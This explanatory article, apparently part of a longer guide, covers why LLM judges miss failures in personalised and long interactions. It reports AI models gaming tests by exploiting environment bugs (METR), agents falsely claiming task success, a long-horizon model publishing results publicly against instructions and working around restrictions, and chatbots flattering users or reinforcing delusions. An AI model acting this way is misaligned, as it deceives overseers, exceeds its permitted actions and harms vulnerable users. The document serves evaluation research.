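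## Why is one rubric not enough when the system adapts to its user?

The same reply can be good for one user and harmful for another. A strict diet plan may suit an athlete but endanger someone recovering from an eating disorder. If people score the plan 5 for the athlete and 1 for the person in recovery, a judge that gets only the text has to give it a single score, which will be off by at least two points for one of them.

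Such a judge also can't tell whether a chatbot adapts well. Suppose one chatbot gives strict plans to athletes and gentle ones to people in recovery, and another does the reverse. If the two groups of users are the same size, both chatbots write the same texts equally often, so the judge gives them the same average score.

### The ceiling for a judge that gets only the text

Ratings vary partly because some texts are better than others for nearly everyone, and partly because users need different things from the same text. Let y be one user's rating, m the average rating of that text across users, and u the difference between the two, so that y = m + u. For every text, u averages zero, so a score that depends only on the text can't correlate with it. If j is the judge's score and σ stands for a standard deviation, then

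$$r(j,y) = \frac{\text{cov}(j,m)}{\sigma_j \sigma_y} = r(j,m) \times \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_y} \le \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_y}$$

The judge's Pearson correlation with individual ratings can therefore be at most the square root of the share of rating variance that lies between texts. If 40% of the variance comes from differences between users, the maximum is √0.6, or about 0.77.

The ceiling can be much lower. Suppose the chatbot also writes a soup recipe that suits both users:

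| Reply | Athlete | Person in recovery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diet plan | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Soup recipe | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The four ratings have a variance of 2.25, and the two averages have a variance of 0.25. Even a judge that predicts both averages exactly can therefore reach a correlation of only √(0.25/2.25), or 0.33, with the ratings.

If a researcher averages each text's human ratings before comparing them with the judge's scores, the ceiling on the correlation disappears. A judge that scores the plan 3 and the recipe 4 then correlates perfectly with the human averages, but its scores still don't show that the plan is dangerous for one of the two users.

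Some of the variation between users is noise, because the same person might give a different rating tomorrow. Of the 40% above, perhaps 25 percentage points reflect real differences in what users need and 15 are noise. A judge given all the relevant information about each user could reach √0.85, or about 0.92.

### Safety scores with and without a user profile

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much a judge's scores change when the judge has information about the user. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts, and had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them. The questions contained nothing about the person asking. People with a postgraduate degree and experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low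 income, a chronic illness and little social support.

OpenAI's o3 then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, which the scale defines as safe. With a profile, they scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability users. For medium-vulnerability users, the score stayed about the same on finance and dropped to 4 on health. For high-vulnerability users, it dropped to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both fields and for all three models.

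The drop shows that the judge's scores depend on the profile, but Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate the judge, o3, against experts, so the lower scores may be wrong. They recommend doing this validation before making definite claims about any model. They regard the consistent pattern across models and fields as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. However, o3 scored everything, so the same pattern would appear if it marked down any advice to poor or ill people.

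Users might solve the problem themselves by mentioning the relevant facts. To test this, the researchers asked 100 regular LLM users per theme which of 14 personal details they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals which details mattered most for safe advice. The two groups' top five details largely overlapped, with an average of 4.5 in common for health and 3.75 for finance. Adding five details to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below what the same answers scored without a profile. People may also disclose less in a real conversation than they say they would.

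Two other benchmarks are based on the same idea. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests user-specific safety both in answers to questions and in the actions of AI agents. *PSG-Agent* (2025) covers eight kinds of situation, including medical, financial and emotional ones, in which the same request may be safe for one user and unsafe for another.

Giving a judge more context doesn't always make its verdicts more accurate. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that personal details in a chatbot's memory can lead the chatbot to misread a harmful request as legitimate. A judge given the same details might make the same mistake.

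### Can a judge predict what a particular user wants?

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models a description of a real person and two possible answers, asked which one that person would choose, and compared the models' choices with the person's own. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, so the researchers could look separately at cases rated about 80 or higher. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best judge overall. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

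| Dataset | All cases | High-certainty cases | Share with high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit (posts that reveal personal details) | 95% | 94% | 46% |
| PRISM (preferred chatbot replies) | 73% | 90% | 12% |
| OpinionQA (answers to opinion surveys) | 63% | 80% | 16% |
| Empathetic Conversation (reactions to news articles) | 59% | 4 out of 4 | 1% |

The average is 72.5%, but it falls to 65% without Personal Reddit. In that dataset, one answer openly matches a detail in the description, so Dong and colleagues doubt that the dataset measures personalisation.

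The paper attributes the poor results mainly to user descriptions that lack the relevant facts. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, barely helps predict which drinks they like. If the judge can abstain when it is unsure, its remaining verdicts are about as accurate as GPT-4's verdicts on ordinary chatbot answers. But on PRISM and OpinionQA, people would still have to judge more than 80% of the cases.

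High certainty may not even mean that the judge has understood the user. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right 73% of the time both with the full user description (720 of 991 cases) and with only its least important detail (723 of 995). It was probably choosing replies that most people would prefer, whoever the user was. Even with only the one detail, it was highly certain in 92 cases and right in 88% of them. So if the judge abstains when it is less certain, the pairs left may mostly be ones in which one reply is better for nearly everyone, but the diet plan is a problem because users need different things. On OpinionQA, however, the full description raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

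Abstention also depends on how well a model can assess its own certainty. GPT-3.5 reported high certainty on almost all the OpinionQA cases but was right in only 57% of them. Offering a "tie" option didn't work as a substitute, because the models rarely chose it.

People who don't know the user have the same difficulty. On 300 OpinionQA cases, groups of three crowd-workers given the same descriptions predicted the person's answer 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. On high-certainty cases, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 and the crowd-workers in 30 of 42. Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 surpassed people on these cases, but the two sets of cases differed, and a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

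It therefore matters whose opinion a personalised judge agrees with. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports 90% agreement (κ = 0.80) between its judge and nine computer science graduate students. Given the same user profile as the judge, the students picked the more personalised and useful of two replies. Their agreement shows that the judge interprets a profile much as other outsiders do, but the users themselves might have chosen differently.

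*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could predict users' reactions to a personalised research assistant. Users said which parts of its output they liked or disliked. Four judges then received the same papers and notes as the user, definitions of what to assess, and six examples. Their predictions were no better than a rule that always gives the more common answer. The test was deliberately hard because it paired each disliked output with a liked one in a similar style. The researchers allow that judges might do better with a lot of extra engineering.

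The results are much better if someone has already turned the user's preferences into explicit criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of the individual criteria (κ = 0.89) across 100 attempts at tasks. For the diet plan, a criterion could be that the reply must not recommend cutting calories to a user with a history of eating disorders. Checking this is fairly easy, but it is difficult to know that this user needs such a criterion, and the agreement figure doesn't measure that.

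### Memory and agreement with the user

A chatbot that adapts to its user may also agree with them too readily. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, ending each prompt with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. GPT-4o judged the models' replies, counting a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

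The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile of the student summarised from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
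| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The judge applied the same test to every reply, so the changes come from the replies rather than from extra information given to the judge. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the memory profile, may matter more than the facts about the user. Some of the increase in sycophancy with conversations may also be unrelated to the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

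GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 sampled replies. If its error rates were the same with and without memory, its mistakes would make the measured increases too small. If it made different mistakes on personalised replies, the measured increases could be too large or too small.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems over several sessions and also found that they may increase sycophancy.

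A judge may find a single supportive reply reasonable, even if the model would have reached a different verdict on the same conflict had it remembered different things about the user. Developers can test for this by asking the same question with several different memories and comparing the answers, as long as the user's history has no bearing on the right answer.

It is less clear whether reflecting a user's political views is a failure. Jain and colleagues also had the students rate how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when a model had correctly inferred a student's views from the conversations than when it couldn't infer them. A student may find this helpful, or it may reinforce opinions that deserve a challenge. The ratings can't settle whether a closer match is good. Users' approval is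 a poor guide here, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

### Personal facts in the wrong place

A chatbot can also use remembered facts where they aren't relevant. For example, a chatbot that knows its user runs marathons might explain how to restart a router by comparing it to pacing a long race. A judge whose rubric rewards using what the chatbot knows about the user would score this reply above a plain answer.

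*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalisation and divides it into irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. The researchers wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories, and two people checked each question. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, while others seem related but don't call for a personal answer. The researchers tested six models, each without memory and with four kinds of memory.

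The table shows some results for GPT-4o-mini, and higher is better in every row. MEMOS is one of the more elaborate memory systems, while simple retrieval only looks up related passages from earlier conversations. The last row comes from LoCoMo, a separate test of the chatbot's memory.

| | No memory | Simple retrieval | MEMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids personal facts on unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 42.7 |
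| Avoids them on questions that only seem related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 36.6 |
| Doesn't accept the user's factual errors | 81.0 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| Varies its replies | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.7 |
| Remembers earlier conversations (LoCoMo) | – | 48.7 | 77.9 |

A developer who looked only at the last row would choose MEMOS over simple retrieval, even though MEMOS put personal facts in the wrong place much more often.

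Memory lowered every model's overall score, by 26% to 61%. These percentages are rough, because some of the printed averages don't match the scores for each question type. The comparison also favors chatbots without memory, which avoid irrelevant personal facts because they have none to use. They would do badly when a user wants a personal answer.

Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved many entries even for unrelated questions. The models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as they gave the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or shortening the memories helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse.

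To measure repetition, the researchers converted a chatbot's replies to different questions into numerical representations, calculated the average similarity s̄ between pairs, and used

$$\text{score} = 1 - \bar{s}$$

A judge that scores one reply at a time can't detect when a system brings up a personal detail too often, even if the judge has the user's full profile. A user may be charmed the first time the system mentions their marathon training and annoyed only by the tenth.

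### PersonalPlan's scoring scales

A rubric for personalisation can at least define its scores clearly. In *PersonalPlan*, Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a system that plans programming lessons for a particular learner, with several AI agents as tutors. An LLM judge gives each plan three separate scores for how well it matches the learner's skills, serves their goal and adapts to their background.

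Each scale describes what earns a 5, a 3 or a 1. For skills, a plan gets a 5 if every stage has the right difficulty, a 3 if one stage is too easy or too hard, and a 1 if two or more are. The judge scores each scale in a separate call, and a formula converts the average to a number from 0 to 1:

$$\text{personalisation} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{d_1+d_2+d_3}{3} - 1\right)$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 3, for example, give 0.67. This is much more specific than G-Eval's coherence prompt.

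Wen and colleagues also tested whether the plans were specific to the learner. They had the system write a plan for a different, randomly chosen learner with the same question, and the judge scored how well it suited the original learner. The larger version of PersonalPlan scored 0.76 with the right profile and 0.22 less, about 0.54, with the wrong one. Much of the score therefore reflects qualities that would suit many learners, which a single high score can't reveal.

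To calibrate the judge, two graduate students rated 100 plans on the same three scales, and Wen and colleagues required a κ of at least 0.65 between the judge and these raters. Meeting this standard shows that the judge rated those plans much as two outsiders did, but not that the learners would have found the plans well suited to them or would have learned more. GPT-4o-mini simulated the learners in the trial lessons, and the researchers leave a fuller check against human raters to future work.

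Clear anchors also can't make up for a missing criterion. None of the three scales explicitly penalises irrelevant references to the learner's life, so a plan could over-personalise and still score well. The training may even encourage this, because it rewards plans that include a larger share of the keywords from the learner's profile.

A broader test gave a different ranking. Three LLM judges played the learner and chose between records of complete lessons. They preferred lessons planned by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to PersonalPlan's, although those two models had scored only 0.53 and 0.67 for personalisation. Wen and colleagues suspect that the larger models were better at things the three scales don't measure, such as the quality of the dialogue.

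### Private data and simulated users

A judge that takes the user into account needs personal information, and the most useful facts are often the most sensitive, such as an illness or a debt. *Puda* (2026) found that when a system shared less personal data, an LLM judge generally gave its output lower scores for personalisation. The size of the loss in personalisation is uncertain, because the judge's scores correlated only moderately with the average scores of eight human raters (r between 0.45 and 0.53).

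A judge may not need all the data a company holds about a user. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a judge's verdicts with 277 ratings by 47 listeners. The judge did about as well with a short written profile of the listener as with the listener's full history. But a profile can still contain sensitive facts. One written for recommending podcasts might also leave out an illness that makes a diet plan dangerous.

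Privacy also makes it harder to repeat a study. Jain and colleagues kept the students' individual queries confidential and let them delete any they didn't want to share, so other researchers can't simply rerun the test on the same conversations. Kempermann and colleagues suggest that users could donate their chats, but they expect donors to be unrepresentative.

Many researchers avoid these problems by inventing users. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, used GPT-5.5 to help create fictional people and contains no real user histories. Invented users cost little, and a researcher can change one fact about a user, such as a history of an eating disorder, and leave everything else the same.

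But a simulated user has only the needs written into its profile or assumed by the model. If the profile doesn't mention the eating disorder, the simulated user may rate the diet plan highly. A judge working from the same profile will probably agree, but its agreement adds no evidence that the plan is safe. When the personalised research assistant was tested, interviews with real users revealed problems that earlier tests without users had missed.

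## Why are failures in long interactions hard for a judge to see?

When Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on dialogue, the judge scored one reply at a time. MT-Bench conversations have only two questions each. But people can exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot, and an AI agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. A developer whose judge scores single replies has to combine many scores into one, and can miss failures that only show up across several replies.

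### What an average hides

Suppose a judge scores all 60 of a chatbot's replies in a conversation from 1 to 5. It gives 57 of them a 5 and three a 2, so the mean is

$$\frac{57 \times 5 + 3 \times 2}{60} = 4.85$$

Averaging a judge's scores for each reply can hide serious failures in a long conversation. A 60-reply conversation with 57 fives and three twos has a mean score of 4.85, and so does one with 51 fives and nine fours. The second conversation has a few small flaws, while the three bad replies in the first might encourage a user to stop taking their medication.

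One alternative is to report the worst turn. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, the judge reads the full transcript and bases its score on the worst turn, even if the chatbot hedges later. But false alarms add up over a long conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 10% of flawless ten-reply conversations and 45% of flawless 60-reply ones. A model that tends to have longer conversations would therefore look worse.

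Neither the mean nor the minimum depends on the order of the replies, so a chatbot that starts badly and recovers can get the same score as one that starts well and gets worse. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues more generally that aggregate scores hide behaviour that appears as a user clarifies or refines a request, but it supports this with an illustrative example, not measurements.

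### Acceptable replies that add up to a failure

A user might suspect that colleagues are sending coded messages through the colours of their clothes. The chatbot first replies that people naturally notice patterns and suggests writing them down. Later it sorts the user's notes into a table, as requested, and calls one coincidence striking. Finally, it helps the user write to a colleague to ask them to stop.

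A judge that sees only one reply at a time could pass all of these replies, because the first is kind, the table is accurate and the letter is polite. But by the end the chatbot is treating the suspicion as a fact, without any new evidence. Giving the judge the earlier messages may not help if the rubric rewards replies that fit the conversation. For example, one criterion in G-Eval's dialogue test was whether a reply kept to the context, and the letter does this better than a reply that suddenly questions the whole idea.

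More ordinary failures can also depend on several turns. In the restaurant-ordering study, Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether confirming is safe depends on what is in the cart. Another customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then writes "just confirm my order", so the agent has to work out which order the customer means.

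The rubric in that study covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of the 30 recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed, 15 concerned keeping track of the order, guardrails, recovery from problems or safety, none of which had a criterion. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about suspected problems with the cart or with confirming an order, 113 of them under brand voice. So the judge may have detected some problems that involved several turns, but it had no suitable criterion for them. The paper is also unclear about how much of a conversation the judge took into account, since it describes the judge as scoring the transcript in one place and only the last turn in another.

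### Instructions spread over several messages

A judge of single replies misses more if chatbots behave differently in long conversations than in short tests. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested for this difference in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of the original instructions is a math problem that asks how long a boy called Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message adds one fact. GPT-4o-mini plays the user.

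The researchers compared this with giving the model the original instruction, and with giving it all the pieces at once as a list. The list shows whether any information got lost in the splitting. They used 600 instructions, 15 models and ten runs of each combination. These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in a list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
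| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, scores were 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces, but only about 5% lower when the pieces came together in a list. An LLM judge scored only the summaries, so the result depends little on LLM judging. LLMs also played the user and extracted the answers, but when the researchers inspected several hundred conversations, they found that this had caused errors in less than 5% of them.

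Most of the loss in performance came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. A developer who runs each conversation once could easily see only a good run.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse when the instruction came in two pieces, so the number of messages doesn't fully explain the drop. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to guess missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answer. When the simulated user repeated all the facts at the end, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it got with the original instruction. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a gap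 between what users mean and what models understand, not a lack of capability, and reports a method that significantly reduces it. The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

When a model guesses at missing details early in a conversation, the mistake is hard for a judge to see. A complete answer to the first message can look more helpful than a question about those details, and only the later messages show that the answer rested on a wrong assumption.

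### Safeguards and sycophancy in longer conversations

Safety behaviour can also get worse during a long conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A test that ends after the first reply would miss the later failure.

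The statement gives no failure rates for long conversations. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had cut undesired responses by 65–80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also claimed that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. These figures measure the model against OpenAI's own definition of a desired response.

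Researchers have found similar changes with sycophancy. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that 7.0% of responses were sycophantic in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.5% in single-turn ones. The judge agreed closely with human labels (κ = 0.87). Rates differed a lot between models. In multi-turn conversations, the rate was 14% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed below 1% in both settings.

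A test's result can depend on the turn at which it stops. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), simulated users tested whether models would take sides on 34 topics. When a neutral user asked directly, models took a side in 96% of conversations by the fourth turn. With indirect questions, the rate started at 8% and caught up only at the fifth turn. To check the judge, the researchers had four models assess the final turns of 300 conversations, and pairs of them disagreed in 10–22% of cases. This shows how much the verdicts depend on the choice of judge, but not whether they were correct.

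Many earlier tests of sycophancy were also short. *SPINE* (2026) mentions one with five turns and another with a single follow-up challenge. Its own conversations run for up to 25 turns, and each challenge is based on the model's previous reply rather than taken from a fixed list.

### Replaying conversations with delusional users

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chatbot conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. The researchers selected 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, that showed at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings for the user.

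The model being tested gets the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes its own reply. For the next message, the researchers go back to the original conversation, so the model's replies never influence what the user writes. GPT-5.1 then rates from 0 to 10 how well each reply matches one of the behaviours, with the preceding messages as context. A cutoff for each behaviour turns the rating into a yes or no. This method agreed with human annotators in 77.9% of cases (κ = 0.57).

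GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 50.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. The figure was 86.2% in the original conversations, most of which were with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lower rate in the new replies doesn't necessarily mean it improved, because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly, and a new attempt by the same model would be expected to look better.

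To test the effect of length, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages. A longer history might contain more bad replies for the chatbot to imitate, so the researchers also estimated the effect of length separately from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. By this estimate, every 100 extra messages made delusion-related behaviour about 4 percentage points more common and discouraging harm about 4 points less common. Sycophancy didn't clearly change.

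The judge's 77.9% accuracy is an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether the judge is as accurate after several hundred messages as after 20. Other researchers can't easily check this, because Moore and colleagues couldn't reliably anonymise the longer versions and didn't release them.

The design also does not test whether a model would lead a user astray itself, only how it continues a conversation in which another chatbot has already done so. The judge still scores one reply at a time. In the example of the coded clothes, a reply that sorts the user's notes into a table might not match any of the 16 behaviours.

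### Judges that get the whole conversation

A judge could instead score the complete conversation as a whole, as in FIGS. Its judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, gives one score for sycophancy and another for how well the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings, so that warmth alone doesn't count as sycophancy. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For sycophancy, kappa was 0.75 between the judge and people, compared with 0.60 between one person and another. The judge's agreement with people fell to 0.63 on a separate test set, so 0.75 may have been too favourable.

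*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found that a judge of whole conversations agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with each other. Two research assistants and Claude Sonnet 4 each rated 160 conversations on measures that included how much the chatbot flattered and agreed with the user. As with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this can happen if the judge makes fewer random errors than a single person.

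These results are good evidence that a judge can recognise flattery and agreement in a full transcript. However, both are usually visible in the wording of particular replies, so they are easier to find than a gradual change.

A judge can also reach the correct overall verdict by luck. *RankJudge* (2026) gives judges two conversations, one with a single flawed reply. The judge has to pick the better conversation, name the round with the flaw and choose the type of flaw from seven options. The last two answers would reveal a judge that prefers the right conversation for the wrong reason. But because each flaw is confined to a single reply, the test doesn't cover failures that develop over many rounds.

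### Checking criteria in long reports and coding sessions

Records of agents' work can be much longer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 items. For each item, a judge has to decide whether an output meets one criterion. The outputs are research reports averaging 7,100 tokens or complete records of coding sessions averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of annotators labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% (κ = 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest.

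In one example, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal passwords and similar secrets, and not to mention this rule. When a user asks for a secret key, the assistant refuses but cites the rule as its reason. The judge is asked to check whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, but it wrongly passes the reply because the assistant didn't reveal the key.

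The table shows balanced accuracy, on which random verdicts would get 50%:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges score close to the human annotators, although the annotators' scores are somewhat inflated because the final labels are based on their own work. So a strong judge can often find the relevant evidence in a long record if someone has told it what to look for. Most judges did worse on coding sessions, but length isn't the only reason, since those sessions also contain failed attempts, repairs and output from software tools. Criteria about tool use were especially hard for some judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72% on these, compared with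 83% on coding sessions overall.

Peng and colleagues then tested variations of the method with six judges on a fifth of the items. A stricter prompt, which required explicit and complete evidence, raised Qwen3.5 27B's result on coding sessions by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but the results only partly support this, because Kimi was the strongest of the six on coding sessions. Only about 170 of the items came from coding sessions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

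Checking several criteria in one call saves the most money on coding sessions, where checking 20 criteria separately means processing about a million tokens for an average session. But with four or five coding criteria per call, every judge became less accurate, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the effect was small and mixed.

Having the judge repeat each judgment and taking the majority verdict also helped, particularly on coding sessions, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Using different judges might, since Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus had only 16–21% of their errors in common on average, but it wouldn't help with a failure that they all miss.

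RuVerBench leaves out criteria that are ambiguous, subjective or made up of several independent conditions. This makes the human labels more reliable, but it might also rule out a criterion such as "the chatbot didn't gradually strengthen the user's false belief". The results measure how well judges check clear criteria in a long record, but not how well they notice problems those criteria don't cover.

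### Web agents that report a false success

A record also contains the agent's own account of its work, which can mislead a judge. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts by four agents at website tasks, such as shopping or posting in a forum. Experts decided whether each attempt had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop.

None of the 12 LLM judges tested exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the attempts each judge called successful had failed. The fixed rules that come with the tasks were more precise, at 84%, but recognised only 56% of the real successes. One rule rejected an answer because it was a full sentence rather than just the name of a national park.

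The table shows the success rates on WebArena, one of the five collections of tasks:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated every agent, especially Qwen. It ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, so a developer relying on this ranking would have chosen the worse of the two agents.

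Some mistakes came from judges trusting an agent's reasoning. In one case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim. In another, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found it but never bought it, and the judge still called the purchase successful. The judges got the agent's reasoning and actions but usually only the final state of the page, so they often couldn't check the agent's account against what had been on the screen at the time.

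Side effects were even harder to judge. When GPT-4o mini flagged an attempt for side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time. A side effect such as an unnecessary purchase can be harmful even if the agent completes the task, so a success rate alone wouldn't reveal it. These judges are older than those in RuVerBench, and current ones would probably do better, but even a better model can't check a claim if the record leaves out the evidence.

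### A scoring rule for a model that cheats

New behaviour can also cause problems for evaluations that don't rely on an LLM judge's opinion. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

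| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The problem here comes from the scoring rule rather than an LLM judge. The choice of rule matters little when cheating is rare, but a lot when it is common. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 50 honest successes, 48 honest failures and two cases of cheating. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 51% if those attempts are excluded, and 52% if cheating counts as success. With 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cases of cheating, the same rules give 40%, 57% and 70%.

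None of the rules is clearly right for the second model. An attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The 11.3 hours from its standard rule is still a plausible number, and a reader who saw only that figure would not have known how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

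### What OpenAI's earlier evaluations missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, the model published its results on a public website despite an instruction to post them only on Slack. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

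Many existing safety controls checked individual actions. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can stop the session. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better.

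OpenAI then repeated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no detection rates. OpenAI also already knew what had gone wrong in these situations, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise a kind of failure the company hadn't seen before.

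## How can an evaluation find failures that nobody has listed?

OpenAI learned of its long-running model's new failures from staff who used the model, not from a test designed to find them. Developers can search for unlisted failures more systematically. People can read conversations without a rubric, or a language model can derive new criteria from the differences between answers. Developers can also use one model to probe another, or use a program to group thousands of real conversations and reveal unexpected patterns.

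### Reading conversations without a rubric

The most direct method is open-ended error analysis, in which people read whole conversations and note whatever seems wrong. For the shop's chatbot, the steps could be:

1. Draw 200 random conversations and give the readers what they need to check the replies, such as the refund policy.
2. Have them describe the main problem in each conversation in their own words, or write that there is none.
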